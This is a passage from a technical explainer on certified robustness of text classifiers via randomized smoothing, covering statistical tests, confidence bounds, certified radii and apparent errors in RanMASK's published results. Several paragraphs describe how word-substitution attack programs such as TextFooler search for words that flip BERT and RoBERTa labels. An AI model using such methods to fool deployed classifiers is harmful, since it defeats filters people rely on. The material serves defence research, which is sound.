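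An older method, published by Gupta and Nagel in 1967, requires a lead that depends only on the sample size and the number of candidates. Hung and Fithian compare it with their own test in a poll of 50 people where one candidate has 30% support and nine others share the rest equally. Their test identifies the leader only about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for the older method. It does better because the lead it requires shrinks when the top two candidates have few votes combined.

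The bound of α is slightly higher than necessary. Hung and Fithian show that, with k labels, the chance of a false statement is at most α(1 − 1/k), because the best label has at least a 1/k chance of winning the vote. With four topics and α = 0.001, this limit is 0.00075. They point out that a user could therefore run the test at the more lenient level of α × k/(k − 1) and still keep the chance of a false statement to at most α.

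With two labels, the more lenient level is 2α, which is equivalent to a one-sided test at α. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) reaches a matching result for two samples from normal distributions. The one-sided test is enough to claim that the winner's true mean is at least as large as the loser's, while the two-sided test supports the stronger claim that it is strictly larger. The weaker claim is enough for a smoothed classifier, because the two claims differ only when the labels tie exactly. A spam filter that samples 100 copies at α = 0.05 could then return "Spam" with 59 votes instead of 61.

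All of these results assume that the user draws the copies independently from one fixed noise distribution.

### Ties

When two labels tie for first place in the sample, the p-value is 1 and PREDICT abstains. A tie for second place makes no difference, because the test gives the same result with either label.

Sood writes that Hung and Fithian's original method does not handle ties properly, and offers a version that does. Any effect on PREDICT is probably small, because PREDICT never returns a label when there is a tie for first place. Even if the flaw affects the sharper bound, the simple argument above still guarantees an error of at most α with two or three labels, and at most 1.5α with four, because it doesn't depend on how the user breaks ties.

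If the two highest vote probabilities are exactly tied, g(x) is undefined and PREDICT abstains with probability at least 1 − α, however many copies the user draws. A large enough sample will separate probabilities that are close but not equal. Repeated abstentions on large samples therefore suggest that a text is close to a tie.

### What abstention costs

Cohen and colleagues measured how often PREDICT abstained on ImageNet in 2019, with α = 0.001.

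| Copies per image | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

PREDICT returned a label other than g's 0% of the time, to the nearest percent. Cohen and colleagues estimated g's label as the most frequent one among 100,000 copies. The wrong labels in the table are therefore g's own mistakes, which the test does not prevent.

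Increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 copies lowered the abstention rate by 11 percentage points. Correct labels rose by four points and wrong labels by seven, so g gets most of the images on which PREDICT had abstained wrong. Abstaining on them reduced accuracy only slightly, and the smaller sample took 0.15 seconds per image instead of 15. Of the labels PREDICT returned, 74% were correct with 100 copies and 70% with 10,000.

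So a close vote on ImageNet was a useful sign that g might be wrong, although the test was not designed to detect mistakes. These rates come from a 2019 image classifier, and a text classifier may behave differently. The abstention rate depends on how many inputs have close votes, which varies with the task, the noise and the base classifier.

Users also need to decide what to do when the classifier abstains. A news site could send an unlabelled item to an editor, but a spam filter has to deliver the message or hold it back. The filter therefore needs a default action, which an attacker who can force abstentions may be able to exploit.

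Choosing α means weighing these drawbacks against the risk of a wrong label. With a larger α, the user gets more answers, but more of them may differ from g's label. When the votes split 58, 30 and 12, the user gets a label at a failure probability of 5%, but at 0.1% must draw more copies or go without a label.

### How text classifiers handle close votes

In RanMASK, the masking method of Zeng and colleagues, the prediction procedure returns the label with the most votes, along with its vote share. It uses no statistical test and never abstains. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies for this step in their certification experiments and 100 in their tests against attacks.

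If a text has two possible labels with vote probabilities of 52% and 48%, the wrong label (the one with 48%) gets more votes in about one in ten runs of 1,000 copies. A procedure without a statistical test returns the wrong label in those runs. At α = 0.05, PREDICT would return it in fewer than one run in a thousand, but would abstain in about 77% of runs. A user who must label every text might reasonably prefer the procedure without a test, as long as nobody attaches a confidence level to its labels.

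The confidence level in RanMASK comes from a separate certification step, which draws another 5,000 copies and computes a lower bound on the vote probability of the chosen label. If the bound is above one half, no other label can have a higher vote probability, so the chosen label is g's label at the stated confidence. The missing test therefore matters only for texts that fail this step.

CERT-ED, the deletion method of Huang and colleagues, uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to compute the certified radius. The label from the first sample can disagree with the certificate from the second, though Huang and colleagues describe this as unlikely. When it happens, they keep the label and report a certified radius of zero.

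This rule gives every text a label, which is convenient when measuring accuracy. For the text with the 52-to-48 split, the two samples have different leaders in about one run in ten. In around 95% of those runs, the sample of 1,000, whose label CERT-ED keeps, has the wrong leader.

A radius of zero can therefore mean either that the label is g's at the stated confidence but a single edit might change it, or that the two samples disagreed about the label. A user who needs to tell these cases apart should record the disagreement separately or treat it as an abstention.

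The different rules also affect comparisons of accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' figure of 65% counts every abstention as incorrect, whereas the accuracies for RanMASK and CERT-ED include labels that won by a single vote.

### Counting votes or averaging scores

Most neural classifiers compute a raw score for each label, called a logit, and choose the label with the highest score. A user who has access to the logits can average each label's logit over all copies, instead of counting votes, and return the label with the highest average.

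Voting and averaging the logits can give different labels. Suppose f's logit for Business is 0.2 higher than its logit for Sci/Tech on two copies, but 3 lower on a third. Business wins the vote two to one, but Sci/Tech has the higher average logit. Voting ignores the size of these differences, which limits the influence of any single copy. It also produces the counts that PREDICT needs, while averaged logits would require a different test.

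Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods against three attack programs. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms from a table of word embeddings, BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest replacements, and DeepWordBug misspells words. They used RoBERTa as the base classifier and masked 90% of the words on AG News and 30% on IMDB. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Collection | Attack | No smoothing | Averaged logits | Votes |
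|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 15.8% | 42.7% | 55.1% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 26.7% | 30.0% | 41.1% |
| AG News | DeepWordBug | 33.0% | 45.4% | 57.5% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 0.5% | 23.5% | 18.0% |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 0.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| IMDB | DeepWordBug | 48.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |

Voting is 11 to 12 points better on AG News but worse on IMDB under two of the three attacks. The IMDB differences may be partly due to chance. Zeng and colleagues say they tested 1,000 texts from each collection, but every IMDB accuracy they report is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests they tested only 200 reviews.

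Zeng and colleagues warn that the advantage of voting may be smaller than it appears. Attack programs like TextFooler and DeepWordBug use the classifier's scores to find the word that affects them most, change it in the way that hurts the correct label most, and repeat until the label flips. When the only score available is a vote share, a change can weaken the correct label on every copy without flipping any votes. The share stays at 100%, so the program can't detect that the change helped.

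The problem should be worst when the copies nearly always agree, and the results fit this explanation. With BERT as the base classifier on AG News, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6% with votes and 26.1% with averaged logits. RanMASK's accuracy with only 5% of the words masked was 68.6% with votes and 13.2% with averaged logits. With 90% masked, the copies disagree far more often, and the accuracies were 51.9% and 47.3%.

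The result for 5% masking is hard to explain as real robustness. Zeng and colleagues note that they can certify almost no word changes at that rate, and most of the apparent protection disappears when the attack program is given finer scores. At 90% masking, most of the protection remains, so more of it is probably real.

Zeng and colleagues recommend voting in deployed systems, where it makes attacks harder, and averaging logits in research that measures how well a defence works. A more direct check would be to take the altered texts that defeat the averaged logits and classify them by vote. If the vote also mislabels most of them, the vote's higher accuracy comes mainly from the attack program's failure to find such texts.

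## How sampling error in the vote share is bounded

PREDICT determines which label leads, but a certified radius also depends on the size of the lead. In the running example, Business received 4,600 of 5,000 votes, a vote share of 0.92. The vote probability may be slightly lower, and a user who overestimates it may certify too many word changes. The user therefore replaces the vote share with a smaller number that the vote probability is unlikely to fall below before computing a radius.

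### Why the votes follow a binomial distribution

Suppose the user settled on Business before drawing the 5,000 copies, and write p for its vote probability. The copies are independent draws from the same noise distribution, so f labels each one Business with probability p and something else with probability 1 − p. The votes for Business then behave like heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Their number K has a binomial distribution:

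P(K = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The standard deviation of K is √(n p (1 − p)). If p is 0.92, a run of 5,000 copies gives 4,600 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 19. Most runs are within 40 votes of the average, so the vote share is usually within 0.008 of the vote probability.

The model requires the user to fix the label and the number of copies in advance. A user who stops sampling as soon as Business is well ahead needs a different kind of bound. The user also has to keep repeated copies, because discarding them would make each draw depend on the ones before it. Of 5,000 draws from the 91,390 possible copies of the news item, about 134 will repeat an earlier one.

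Zeng and colleagues describe the same model for RanMASK but set p equal to the vote share, which confuses the unknown probability with its estimate. If the two were equal, there would be no sampling error to bound. The mistake is harmless because they then use the standard formula.

### What a lower confidence bound means

A lower confidence bound is a rule that turns a vote count k into a number L(k). The rule has confidence level 1 − α if

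P( L(K) > p ) ≤ α for every possible value of p

If the user repeated the whole sampling procedure many times, the bound would exceed the true vote probability in at most a fraction α of the runs.

Suppose again that p is 0.92. With α = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson rule (derived below) gives a bound above 0.92 only if Business gets at least 4,632 votes, which happens in about 4.9% of runs. If Business got 4,650 votes, the user would report a bound of 0.924, which is too high, and could not detect the mistake from the votes.

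The 95% probability applies to the procedure, not to any single result. For 4,600 votes the rule gives 0.913, and the statement "p is at least 0.913" is either true or false. To say it has a 95% chance of being true, the user would need to know how likely each value of p was before the vote, and the method assumes nothing about that.

The 95% applies only to the bound and is not the chance that Business is the right label for this item. PREDICT's tiny p-value already gave much stronger evidence that Business is g's label.

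### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Clopper and Pearson published the standard bound in 1934. The idea is to go through the possible values of p and reject those that are too small to explain the votes. For a candidate value p, let T(p) be the probability of getting at least k votes out of n:

T(p) = P(K ≥ k) = the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) for j from k to n

T(p) rises steadily from 0 to 1 as p rises. With p = 0.90, the chance of 4,600 or more votes for Business is less than one in a million, so 0.90 is not a plausible value. With p = 0.91, the chance is about 0.7%, which is still below 5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound L is the value at which the chance is exactly α:

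T(L) = α

For 4,600 votes out of 5,000 and α = 0.05, L is about 0.913.

The bound is false when it exceeds the true value p. Because T rises with p, the bound for a count k exceeds the true value only if the chance of k or more votes, computed at that value, is below α. Let k* be the smallest count for which this holds. The bound is false only when K is at least k*, and the chance of that is below α by the definition of k*, so the rule has the stated confidence. In the example with p = 0.92, k* is 4,632.

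Solving T(L) = α by trial and error would work, but there is a shortcut. Imagine drawing n random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each number is below p with probability p, so the count of numbers below p has the same binomial distribution as the votes. At least k of them are below p exactly when the k-th smallest is below p. The k-th smallest of n such numbers has a known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. T(p) is therefore the probability that a Beta-distributed number is below p, and

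L = the α-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

The α-quantile of a distribution is the value that a random draw from it falls below with probability α. For the news item, L is the 0.05-quantile of Beta(4600, 401). If Business gets no votes, L is zero.

Statistical software often returns a two-sided interval and splits the failure probability between its two ends. Cohen and colleagues therefore compute an interval with failure probability 2α and use only the lower end. A user who enters α gets a valid bound that is slightly lower than necessary, 0.912 instead of 0.913.

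The rule is conservative because votes come in whole numbers. In the example, requiring 4,631 votes would make the bound false in more than 5% of runs, while requiring 4,632 makes it false in 4.9%. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes an optimal randomized version of the bound. Randomizing can help when there are few votes, but the gain here is tiny because a bound randomized in the usual way lies between the ordinary bounds for 4,600 and 4,601 votes, which are about 0.0002 apart.

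### The Hoeffding bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound that a user can compute on a pocket calculator. It limits the chance that the vote share exceeds p by t or more. The derivation has four steps, in which s is any positive number:

1. The event K ≥ n(p + t) is the same as e^(sK) ≥ e^(sn(p + t)). A positive random quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level (Markov's inequality), so the chance is at most the average of e^(sK) divided by e^(sn(p + t)).
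2. The votes are independent, so the average of e^(sK) is the product of n identical factors, (1 − p + p e^s)^n.
3. Each factor is at most e^(sp + s²/8), whatever the value of p. This is Hoeffding's lemma. Substituting it cancels p and leaves a limit of e^(n(s²/8 − st)).
4. The limit is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²).

Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to α and solving for t gives the bound:

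L = vote share − √( log(1/α) / (2n) )

The logarithm is natural. For n = 5,000 and α = 0.05, the amount subtracted is 0.017, so the bound for Business is 0.903.

The table compares the two bounds for three possible results with 5,000 copies. "C–P" stands for Clopper–Pearson.

| Votes for the label | C–P, α = 0.05 | Hoeffding, α = 0.05 | C–P, α = 0.001 | Hoeffding, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
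| 3,000 (60%) | 0.588 | 0.583 | 0.578 | 0.574 |
| 4,600 (92%) | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.907 | 0.894 |
| 5,000 (100%) | 0.9994 | 0.983 | 0.9986 | 0.974 |

Hoeffding's bound is always lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound, and the difference grows as the vote becomes more one-sided. Hoeffding's bound subtracts the same amount from every vote share, and that amount must be large enough for an evenly split vote, where chance variation is greatest. At a vote probability of 0.92, the variance of a single vote is 0.074, less than a third of the 0.25 it would be at one half. The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for this smaller variance. There is little reason to use Hoeffding's bound for a single label when a computer is available to calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound.

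Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 makes false bounds fifty times rarer but lowers the Clopper–Pearson bound for Business by only 0.006. Cohen and colleagues similarly found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α. When the sample is large, a strict confidence level therefore reduces the bound only slightly.

### Choosing the label and bounding it on separate samples

In the example so far, the user chose Business before seeing the votes. In practice, the user learns the leading label from the votes, which biases the bound if it is computed from the same votes.

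Suppose a text has ten possible labels, each with a vote probability of exactly 10%, and the user draws 100 copies. For a label chosen in advance, the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.05 exceeds 0.1 only if that label gets 16 or more votes, which happens in 4.0% of runs. But the leading label is the one with the most votes of the ten, and it gets 16 or more in over a third of runs, so a bound computed for it is false far more often than the nominal 5%.

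CERTIFY, the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues, avoids this by drawing two samples:

1. Draw n₀ random copies, the selection sample, and take the label with the most votes as the candidate.
2. Draw n fresh copies, the estimation sample, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the candidate's vote probability at failure probability α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the certified radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise, abstain.

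The fresh copies are independent of the selection sample, so whichever label the user picked in step 1, its votes in the estimation sample are binomial and the bound is false with probability at most α. Since this holds for every possible candidate, the overall probability that the bound is false is also at most α. Adding the selection votes to the count in step 2 would bring the bias back.

The selection sample can be small because a wrong candidate rarely leads to a false certificate. If g's label has a vote probability above one half, every other label has one below one half. The lower bound for a wrong candidate therefore exceeds one half with probability at most α, and otherwise the user abstains. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies for selection and 100,000 for estimation, since one label clearly dominated for most images.

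A small selection sample loses some certificates when the vote is close. If two labels have vote probabilities of 52% and 48%, a selection sample of 100 copies yields the wrong candidate about a third of the time, and the user then almost always abstains. With the right candidate, 100,000 copies would usually have been enough for a certificate at α = 0.001. Zeng, Huang and their colleagues reduce these losses by using 1,000 selection copies.

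Reusing one sample would be less harmful in CERTIFY than in the ten-label example. A certificate needs a bound above one half, and because vote probabilities add up to 1, at most two labels can be close to one half at once. The chance of a false certificate would therefore be at most 2α. With two labels at exactly 50% each, 100 copies and α = 0.05, the chance would be 8.9%. A user could avoid the second sample by running CERTIFY with α/2 in place of α. In the running example, this lowers the bound slightly, from 0.913 to 0.912. The two-sample procedure is easier to justify, though, and adds only 0.1% to the number of copies Cohen and colleagues use.

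### Bounding the other labels

A certificate has to show that the leading label stays ahead of every other label, so the user also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's vote probability. CERTIFY gets this bound by subtracting the leading label's lower bound from 1. If Business has a vote probability of at least 0.913, the other three topics share at most 0.087, so the runner-up can't have more than that. The upper bound holds whenever the lower bound does, so the user doesn't need to divide α between them.

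Subtraction assigns all the remaining probability to one rival. Cohen and colleagues found this fairly accurate on images, where most of the votes that didn't go to the leader went to a single runner-up. It is also fairly accurate in the running example, where Sci/Tech has 300 of the 400 other votes.

Subtracting the leading label's lower bound from 100% gives no useful limit on a rival's probability when the leader has less than half of the votes. Suppose 5,000 votes split into 2,300 for Business and 900 for each of the other three topics. Business is 28 percentage points ahead, but subtraction gives an upper bound of 55% for a rival, so CERTIFY abstains. Drawing more copies would not help if the true vote probabilities are 46% and 18%.

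The alternative is to bound each label separately, with a lower bound for the leader and an upper bound for each rival, dividing α equally among the labels. The user finds a rival's upper bound by applying the same method to the votes that the rival did not get. With k labels, each bound is false with probability at most α/k, so the probability that at least one is false is at most the sum, α. This argument, called a union bound, holds even though the vote counts depend on one another.

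With four topics and α = 0.05, each bound gets a failure probability of 0.0125. In the 2,300-vote example, Business has a vote probability of at least 0.444, and each other topic has at most 0.193. The lead is at least 0.25, which may be enough for a certificate.

Separate bounds also help slightly in the running example. They put Business at 0.911 or more and Sci/Tech at 0.068 or less, so the lead is at least 0.843, compared with 0.827 by subtraction. Dividing α among many labels loosens the bounds surprisingly little. With 1,000 labels instead of four, the lower bound for Business would fall only to 0.904.

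These calculations assume that a selection sample has already identified the leader. The runner-up doesn't have to be identified in advance, because the user computes an upper bound for every rival and takes the highest. In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues prove their certificate for any pair of bounds on the leader and the runner-up that hold jointly with confidence 1 − α. Both subtraction and separate bounds meet this condition.

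### The test in SAFER

Ye and colleagues combine Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound. Their test asks whether the correct label y keeps its lead under every permitted synonym swap. Let q be the most by which such swaps can change any label's vote probability. An attack could lower the vote probability of y by q and raise a rival's by q, so the label is safe if

Δ = p_y − (highest p_c among the other labels) − 2q

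is above zero. The value of q comes from the synonym lists and involves no sampling, but the two vote probabilities do have to be estimated. Ye and colleagues replace them with vote shares, which gives an estimate of Δ, and then subtract a penalty for sampling error:

penalty = 2 × √( (log(1/δ) + log|Y|) / (2n) )

Here δ is the failure probability, called α elsewhere, and |Y| is the number of labels. The method certifies a text if the estimate of Δ is larger than the penalty.

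They state this result without a derivation, but it follows in a few lines. The estimate of Δ can be too high because the vote share of y is too high or because a rival's share is too low. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of these errors reaches size t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). There is one such error for each label, so the chance that any reaches t is at most |Y| × e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root in the formula. The formula multiplies it by 2 because y's share could be too high by t while the leading rival's share is too low by t.

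Ye and colleagues use δ = 0.01 and n = 5,000 throughout. For IMDB, which has two labels, log(1/δ) is 4.605 and log|Y| is 0.693. Dividing their sum by 2n, or 10,000, gives 0.00053. The square root of this is 0.023, and the penalty is twice that, 0.046. For Amazon reviews, their second collection, which has five labels, the penalty is 0.050.

Suppose 4,500 of 5,000 copies of a film review get the correct label, so the shares are 0.90 and 0.10. If q is 0.35, the estimate of Δ is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, which exceeds 0.046, and the review is certified. If q is 0.38, the estimate is 0.04, which is positive but below 0.046, so sampling error could account for it and the test fails.

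The Clopper–Pearson bound would have certified the review in both cases. At α = 0.01, the correct label's vote probability is at least 0.890, so its lead is at least 0.779, only 0.021 below the observed 0.80. Even for an evenly split vote, the gap would be about 0.033. Ye and colleagues could therefore have certified more reviews from the same votes at the same confidence level, but they do not publish the vote counts that would show how many.

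### Testing against a known label

The test in SAFER uses the correct label y, which the researcher looks up in the test set. RanMASK's certification procedure also takes y as an input. If y does not win the vote on the first sample, the procedure returns "N/A". Otherwise, it computes the Clopper–Pearson bound for y from the second sample.

This is reasonable when the aim is to measure certified accuracy, which counts only correct labels. It also makes the statistics easier, because the researcher knows the correct label y before drawing any copies. There is therefore no selection bias, and Ye and colleagues can safely use a single sample. A deployed system, however, does not know y.

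To deploy RanMASK, the user need only replace y with the winner of the first vote, as in CERTIFY. Whenever that winner is the correct label, the bound is computed as before. The change affects only the texts that used to return "N/A". On AG News with 90% of the words masked, the first vote picked the wrong topic for 8.9% of the texts. A deployed system would bound these wrong labels too, and would issue valid certificates for some of them.

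In SAFER, the user would have to pick the leading label from the votes and then test it. If the user uses the same sample for both steps, the tested label is not fixed in advance, and any label's share might be too high or too low. Allowing for both errors doubles the number of events in the union bound, so log|Y| becomes log(2|Y|). For Amazon reviews, the penalty rises from 0.050 to 0.053. With two labels, the original penalty is enough, because one label's share is too high exactly when the other's is too low.

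Passing the test in an evaluation means that the label is both correct and stable, but in deployment it means only that g's label is stable. Cohen and colleagues distinguish these properties by calling a prediction "correct" if it matches the true label and "accurate" if it matches g's. To estimate how often predictions are incorrect, a user needs labelled texts similar to those the system will receive.

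Even with labelled texts, false certificates can inflate the certified accuracy, so Cohen and colleagues derive a correction. If a fraction A of m test texts receive the correct label and a certificate at the chosen radius, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy is at least

( A − α − √( 2α(1 − α) log(1/ρ) / m ) − log(1/ρ) / (3m) ) / (1 − α)

They call the effect of this correction negligible on ImageNet, where they used 500 images and set both α and ρ to 0.001. Their certified accuracy falls from 49% to 48.0%. The formula lowers SAFER's 87.35% on 1,250 IMDB reviews to 86.0%, with δ = 0.01 in place of α and the same ρ.

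At α = 0.05, which Zeng and Huang and their colleagues use, the correction is no longer negligible. If 50% of 1,000 test texts were certified, the formula would guarantee only 44.4%. The true loss is probably much smaller, because the formula assumes that every text without a genuine guarantee has the full 5% chance of a false certificate, and most such texts are far from the threshold. Still, a lead of two or three points in certified accuracy is weaker evidence at α = 0.05 than at α = 0.001.

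## How many word changes the label withstands

In the running example, the user knows with 95% confidence that Business has a vote probability of at least 0.913 on the news item as written. An attacked version has its own vote probabilities, and there are too many possible versions to sample them all. The user therefore needs an upper bound on how much a given number of word changes can alter the vote probabilities.

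### Why similar texts get similar votes

Take two texts, x and x′, and draw a copy of each using the same random choices, for example by masking the same positions. Let q be the probability that the two copies differ. When the copies are identical, f gives them the same label, so a label can gain or lose votes only in the remaining fraction q of the draws. For every label c,

|p_c(x′) − p_c(x)| ≤ q

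In the worst case, all of these draws take a vote from the leading label and give it to the runner-up, so the label is safe if the leader is ahead by more than 2q, as in SAFER's test. If the user has only a lower bound L on the leader's vote probability and bounds the runner-up by 1 − L, the condition becomes

L − q > 1/2

The certificates for masking, synonym swaps and deletion all use this argument. They differ mainly in how they calculate q.

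### The radius for masking

Two masked copies are identical if the mask hides every word that the attacker changed. If the text has h words, of which the mask keeps k and the attacker changes d, there are C(h − d, k) ways to keep only unchanged words, out of C(h, k) ways in total. The probability that the copies differ is therefore at most

Δ(d) = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

Suppose the attacker changes four words in the 40-word item. The four kept words all come from the other 36 with probability 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37, or 0.645, so Δ(4) is 1 − 0.645 = 0.355.

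| Words changed | Δ(d) | Business keeps at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.636 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.558 |
| 5 | 0.427 | 0.486 |
| 6 | 0.493 | 0.420 |

The probability of Business stays above one half after four word changes, whichever words the attacker picks, but may not after five, so the certified radius is 4.

The noise also limits the radius. If all 5,000 copies had voted Business, the lower bound would be 0.9994 and the radius would be 6. Seven changes could affect 55% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote could not certify a radius of 7.

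Using separate bounds for each label is almost enough to certify a fifth word change. The bounds put Business at least 0.843 ahead of Sci/Tech, but certifying five changes requires a lead of more than 0.854. The observed lead is 0.86, so the user could certify five changes if the observed vote shares were known to be exact.

### The factor β in RanMASK

Zeng and colleagues subtract less than Δ(d). Their theorem for RanMASK is

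p_c(x) − p_c(x′) ≤ β Δ(d)

Here β is the probability that f gives label c to a copy of the original text, given that the copy shows at least one of the positions the attacker changed. The theorem is correct because a label can lose only the votes it had. If 80% of the affected copies voted Business, an attack can reduce Business's share of the vote by at most 80% of Δ(d).

β depends on which positions the attacker chooses, so Zeng and colleagues estimate it as an average over random positions. They drew 200 random sets of positions and 10,000 masks for each set, then discarded the masks that hid every position in the set. They computed the label's vote share among the remaining masks and averaged it over the sets. The result was very close to p_c(x) on AG News and SST-2. Their certification procedure therefore replaces β with the label's vote share, without bounding the error.

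The close match would occur with any classifier. Every masked copy shows the same number of words, so each is equally likely to show at least one position from a randomly chosen set. Each copy therefore counts equally when β is averaged over all sets of d positions, and the average is exactly p_c(x). The match is not evidence about β for the worst set of positions, which is the one an attacker looks for.

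The substitution makes certificates easier to obtain. The next table shows the vote probability a label needs in the 40-word item, ignoring sampling error.

| Words changed | Needed with β = 1 | Needed with β = vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.777 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 0.855 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.985 |

The difference is small when the vote is nearly unanimous, because β is then close to 1. It matters in the running example, where β = 0.92. The bound after five changes is then 0.913 − 0.92 × 0.427, or 0.520, so RanMASK would certify five words.

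Suppose five words of the item reveal its topic, and f labels a copy Business whenever at least one of them is visible. These copies make up 42.7% of the total. If f also labels 86% of the other copies Business, the overall vote probability is 0.92. An attacker who replaces the five words can change the label of all the copies in the 42.7%, which lowers the probability of Business to 0.493, just under half. The true β for these positions is 1.

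Whether the label then changes depends on the runner-up's starting value. If Sci/Tech started with exactly 6%, it could reach only 0.487 and would narrowly lose, but if it started with the whole remaining 8%, it could reach 0.507 and win. The sampled votes don't rule out a change of label, because they are compatible with starting values of 0.911 for Business and 0.068 for Sci/Tech, and Sci/Tech could then win by 0.495 to 0.484.

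This example is artificial, but attack programs search for the words that most influence the label, and β is likely to be higher than average for those words.

In the 2023 journal version of the paper, Zeng and colleagues keep β and argue that it makes the bound tighter because it is "always positive and far less than 1 by its definition". The definition allows β to equal 1, which happens whenever all the affected copies vote for the label. Their claim also conflicts with their own approximation, under which a label with 99% of the votes has a β of 0.99. The image method by Levine and Feizi that RanMASK adapts sets β to 1, which is safe for every set of positions.

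A user could benefit from β without this risk by checking every set of positions. For each set, the user would estimate the fraction of all copies that both hide the whole set and vote Business. If that fraction is above one half for every set, no attack on that many words can change the label. The 40-word item has 658,008 sets of five positions, and a Hoeffding bound that covers all of them at α = 0.05 subtracts 0.040 from each estimate. The average fraction is about 0.92 × 0.573, or 0.527, and subtracting 0.040 leaves 0.487, which is below one half, so the user still could not certify a fifth word with 5,000 copies.

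### Published radii that seem one word too high

The median radii reported for RanMASK also appear to contain a counting error. With 40% of the words masked, a given word is visible in about 60% of the copies, so changing it could affect 60% of the votes. If a label has vote share s, the formula with β = s guarantees it only s − 0.6s, or 0.4s, after the change. This can never exceed one half, so no text can have a certified radius of 1 at that masking rate. Yet Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of 1 at 40% masking on both AG News and SST-2. On SST-2 they also report it at 20% and 30%, where a certificate is even harder to obtain.

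The published pseudocode starts with d = 0, adds 1 to d each time the test succeeds, stops at the first failure and returns d. The returned value is therefore the number of changes that failed the test, which is one more than the largest number that passed. In the running example, it would return 6 instead of 5, or 5 instead of 4 with β = 1.

In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK on AG News and got a median radius one word lower at each masking rate they tried.

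| Words masked | Zeng and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 5 | 4 |
| 95% | 5 | 4 |

Other differences could have contributed. Huang and colleagues trained their own base classifier, used 4,000 copies instead of 5,000 to compute the radius, and tested all 7,600 texts instead of 1,000. But the radii at 40% masking are impossible under either value of β, so the counting error is the more likely explanation. If so, RanMASK's main results should be four words instead of five on AG News, and one instead of two on SST-2. With β = 1 they might be even lower.

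### The certificate for synonym swaps

In SAFER, the copies never hide a word completely. The method instead relies on the overlap between the perturbation sets of a word and its synonyms. Ye and colleagues define the overlap of a word w as the smallest fraction of its perturbation set that it shares with any of its synonyms:

overlap(w) = the smallest value of |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)| over all synonyms w′ of w

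They assume that synonyms have perturbation sets of equal size. The original and the attacked text then have equally many possible copies, all with the same probability. A copy can come from both texts only if the replacement at every position belongs to both perturbation sets. If the attacker may change R words, the worst choice is the R words with the smallest overlaps, and

q = 1 − (the product of the R smallest overlaps)

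The perturbation sets satisfy the assumption about size, because synonyms either share one set or have sets of exactly K words each.

Small losses of overlap add up quickly. Suppose ten words in a film review have synonyms with different perturbation sets, each with an overlap of 95%. If the attacker can change them all, q is 1 − 0.95^10, or 0.40. With SAFER's penalty of 0.046 for sampling error, the correct label needs a lead of about 0.85, or more than 92% of the votes. With 14 such words, q is 0.51, and even a unanimous vote is not enough.

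An average IMDB review has 231 words, yet SAFER certifies most reviews against an attacker who can change every word that has a synonym. The overlap must therefore be exactly 1 for most words, either because they have no synonyms or because their synonyms have the same perturbation set.

Ye and colleagues also prove that a tighter bound would require more information about f than the vote probabilities of the top two labels. They construct a base classifier that gives the correct label to copies that only the original can produce, and the runner-up to copies that only the attacked text can produce. Its votes on the original match those the user observed, but the attack lowers the correct label's vote probability by as much as the bound allows.

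The SAFER paper compares its method with two from 2019, one by Robin Jia and colleagues and one by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues. Both use interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that each layer of a network can take when the attacker swaps words. This calculation requires no random copies, so its certificates hold with certainty, while SAFER's hold with 99% confidence. The table shows certified accuracy when the attacker may change every word.

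| Method | Base classifier | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Word-based convolutional network | 79.74% | 14.00% |
| Po-Sen Huang and colleagues | Word-based convolutional network | 78.74% | 12.36% |
| SAFER | Word-based convolutional network | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| SAFER | Character-based convolutional network | 82.03% | not reported |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | not reported |

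With the same type of network, SAFER's lead on IMDB is only 1.4 points, or 18 of the 1,250 reviews tested. Cohen and colleagues' correction for false certificates, with ρ = 0.001, is enough to remove this lead, but not the lead of almost 11 points on Amazon, which was measured on 6,500 reviews.

SAFER's clearer advantage is that it can use better base classifiers. Computing interval bounds requires tracking the calculations inside the network, and Ye and colleagues say that the earlier methods can't be applied to BERT. SAFER uses only the labels that the classifier outputs, and most of its improvement on IMDB comes from switching to BERT.

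### The radius in edit distance

For deletion, the simplest case is again an attacker who replaces r words. The copies of the two texts are identical if the noise deletes all r of them, which happens with probability p_del^r. So q is 1 − p_del^r, and the label is safe if

lead > 2 × (1 − p_del^r)

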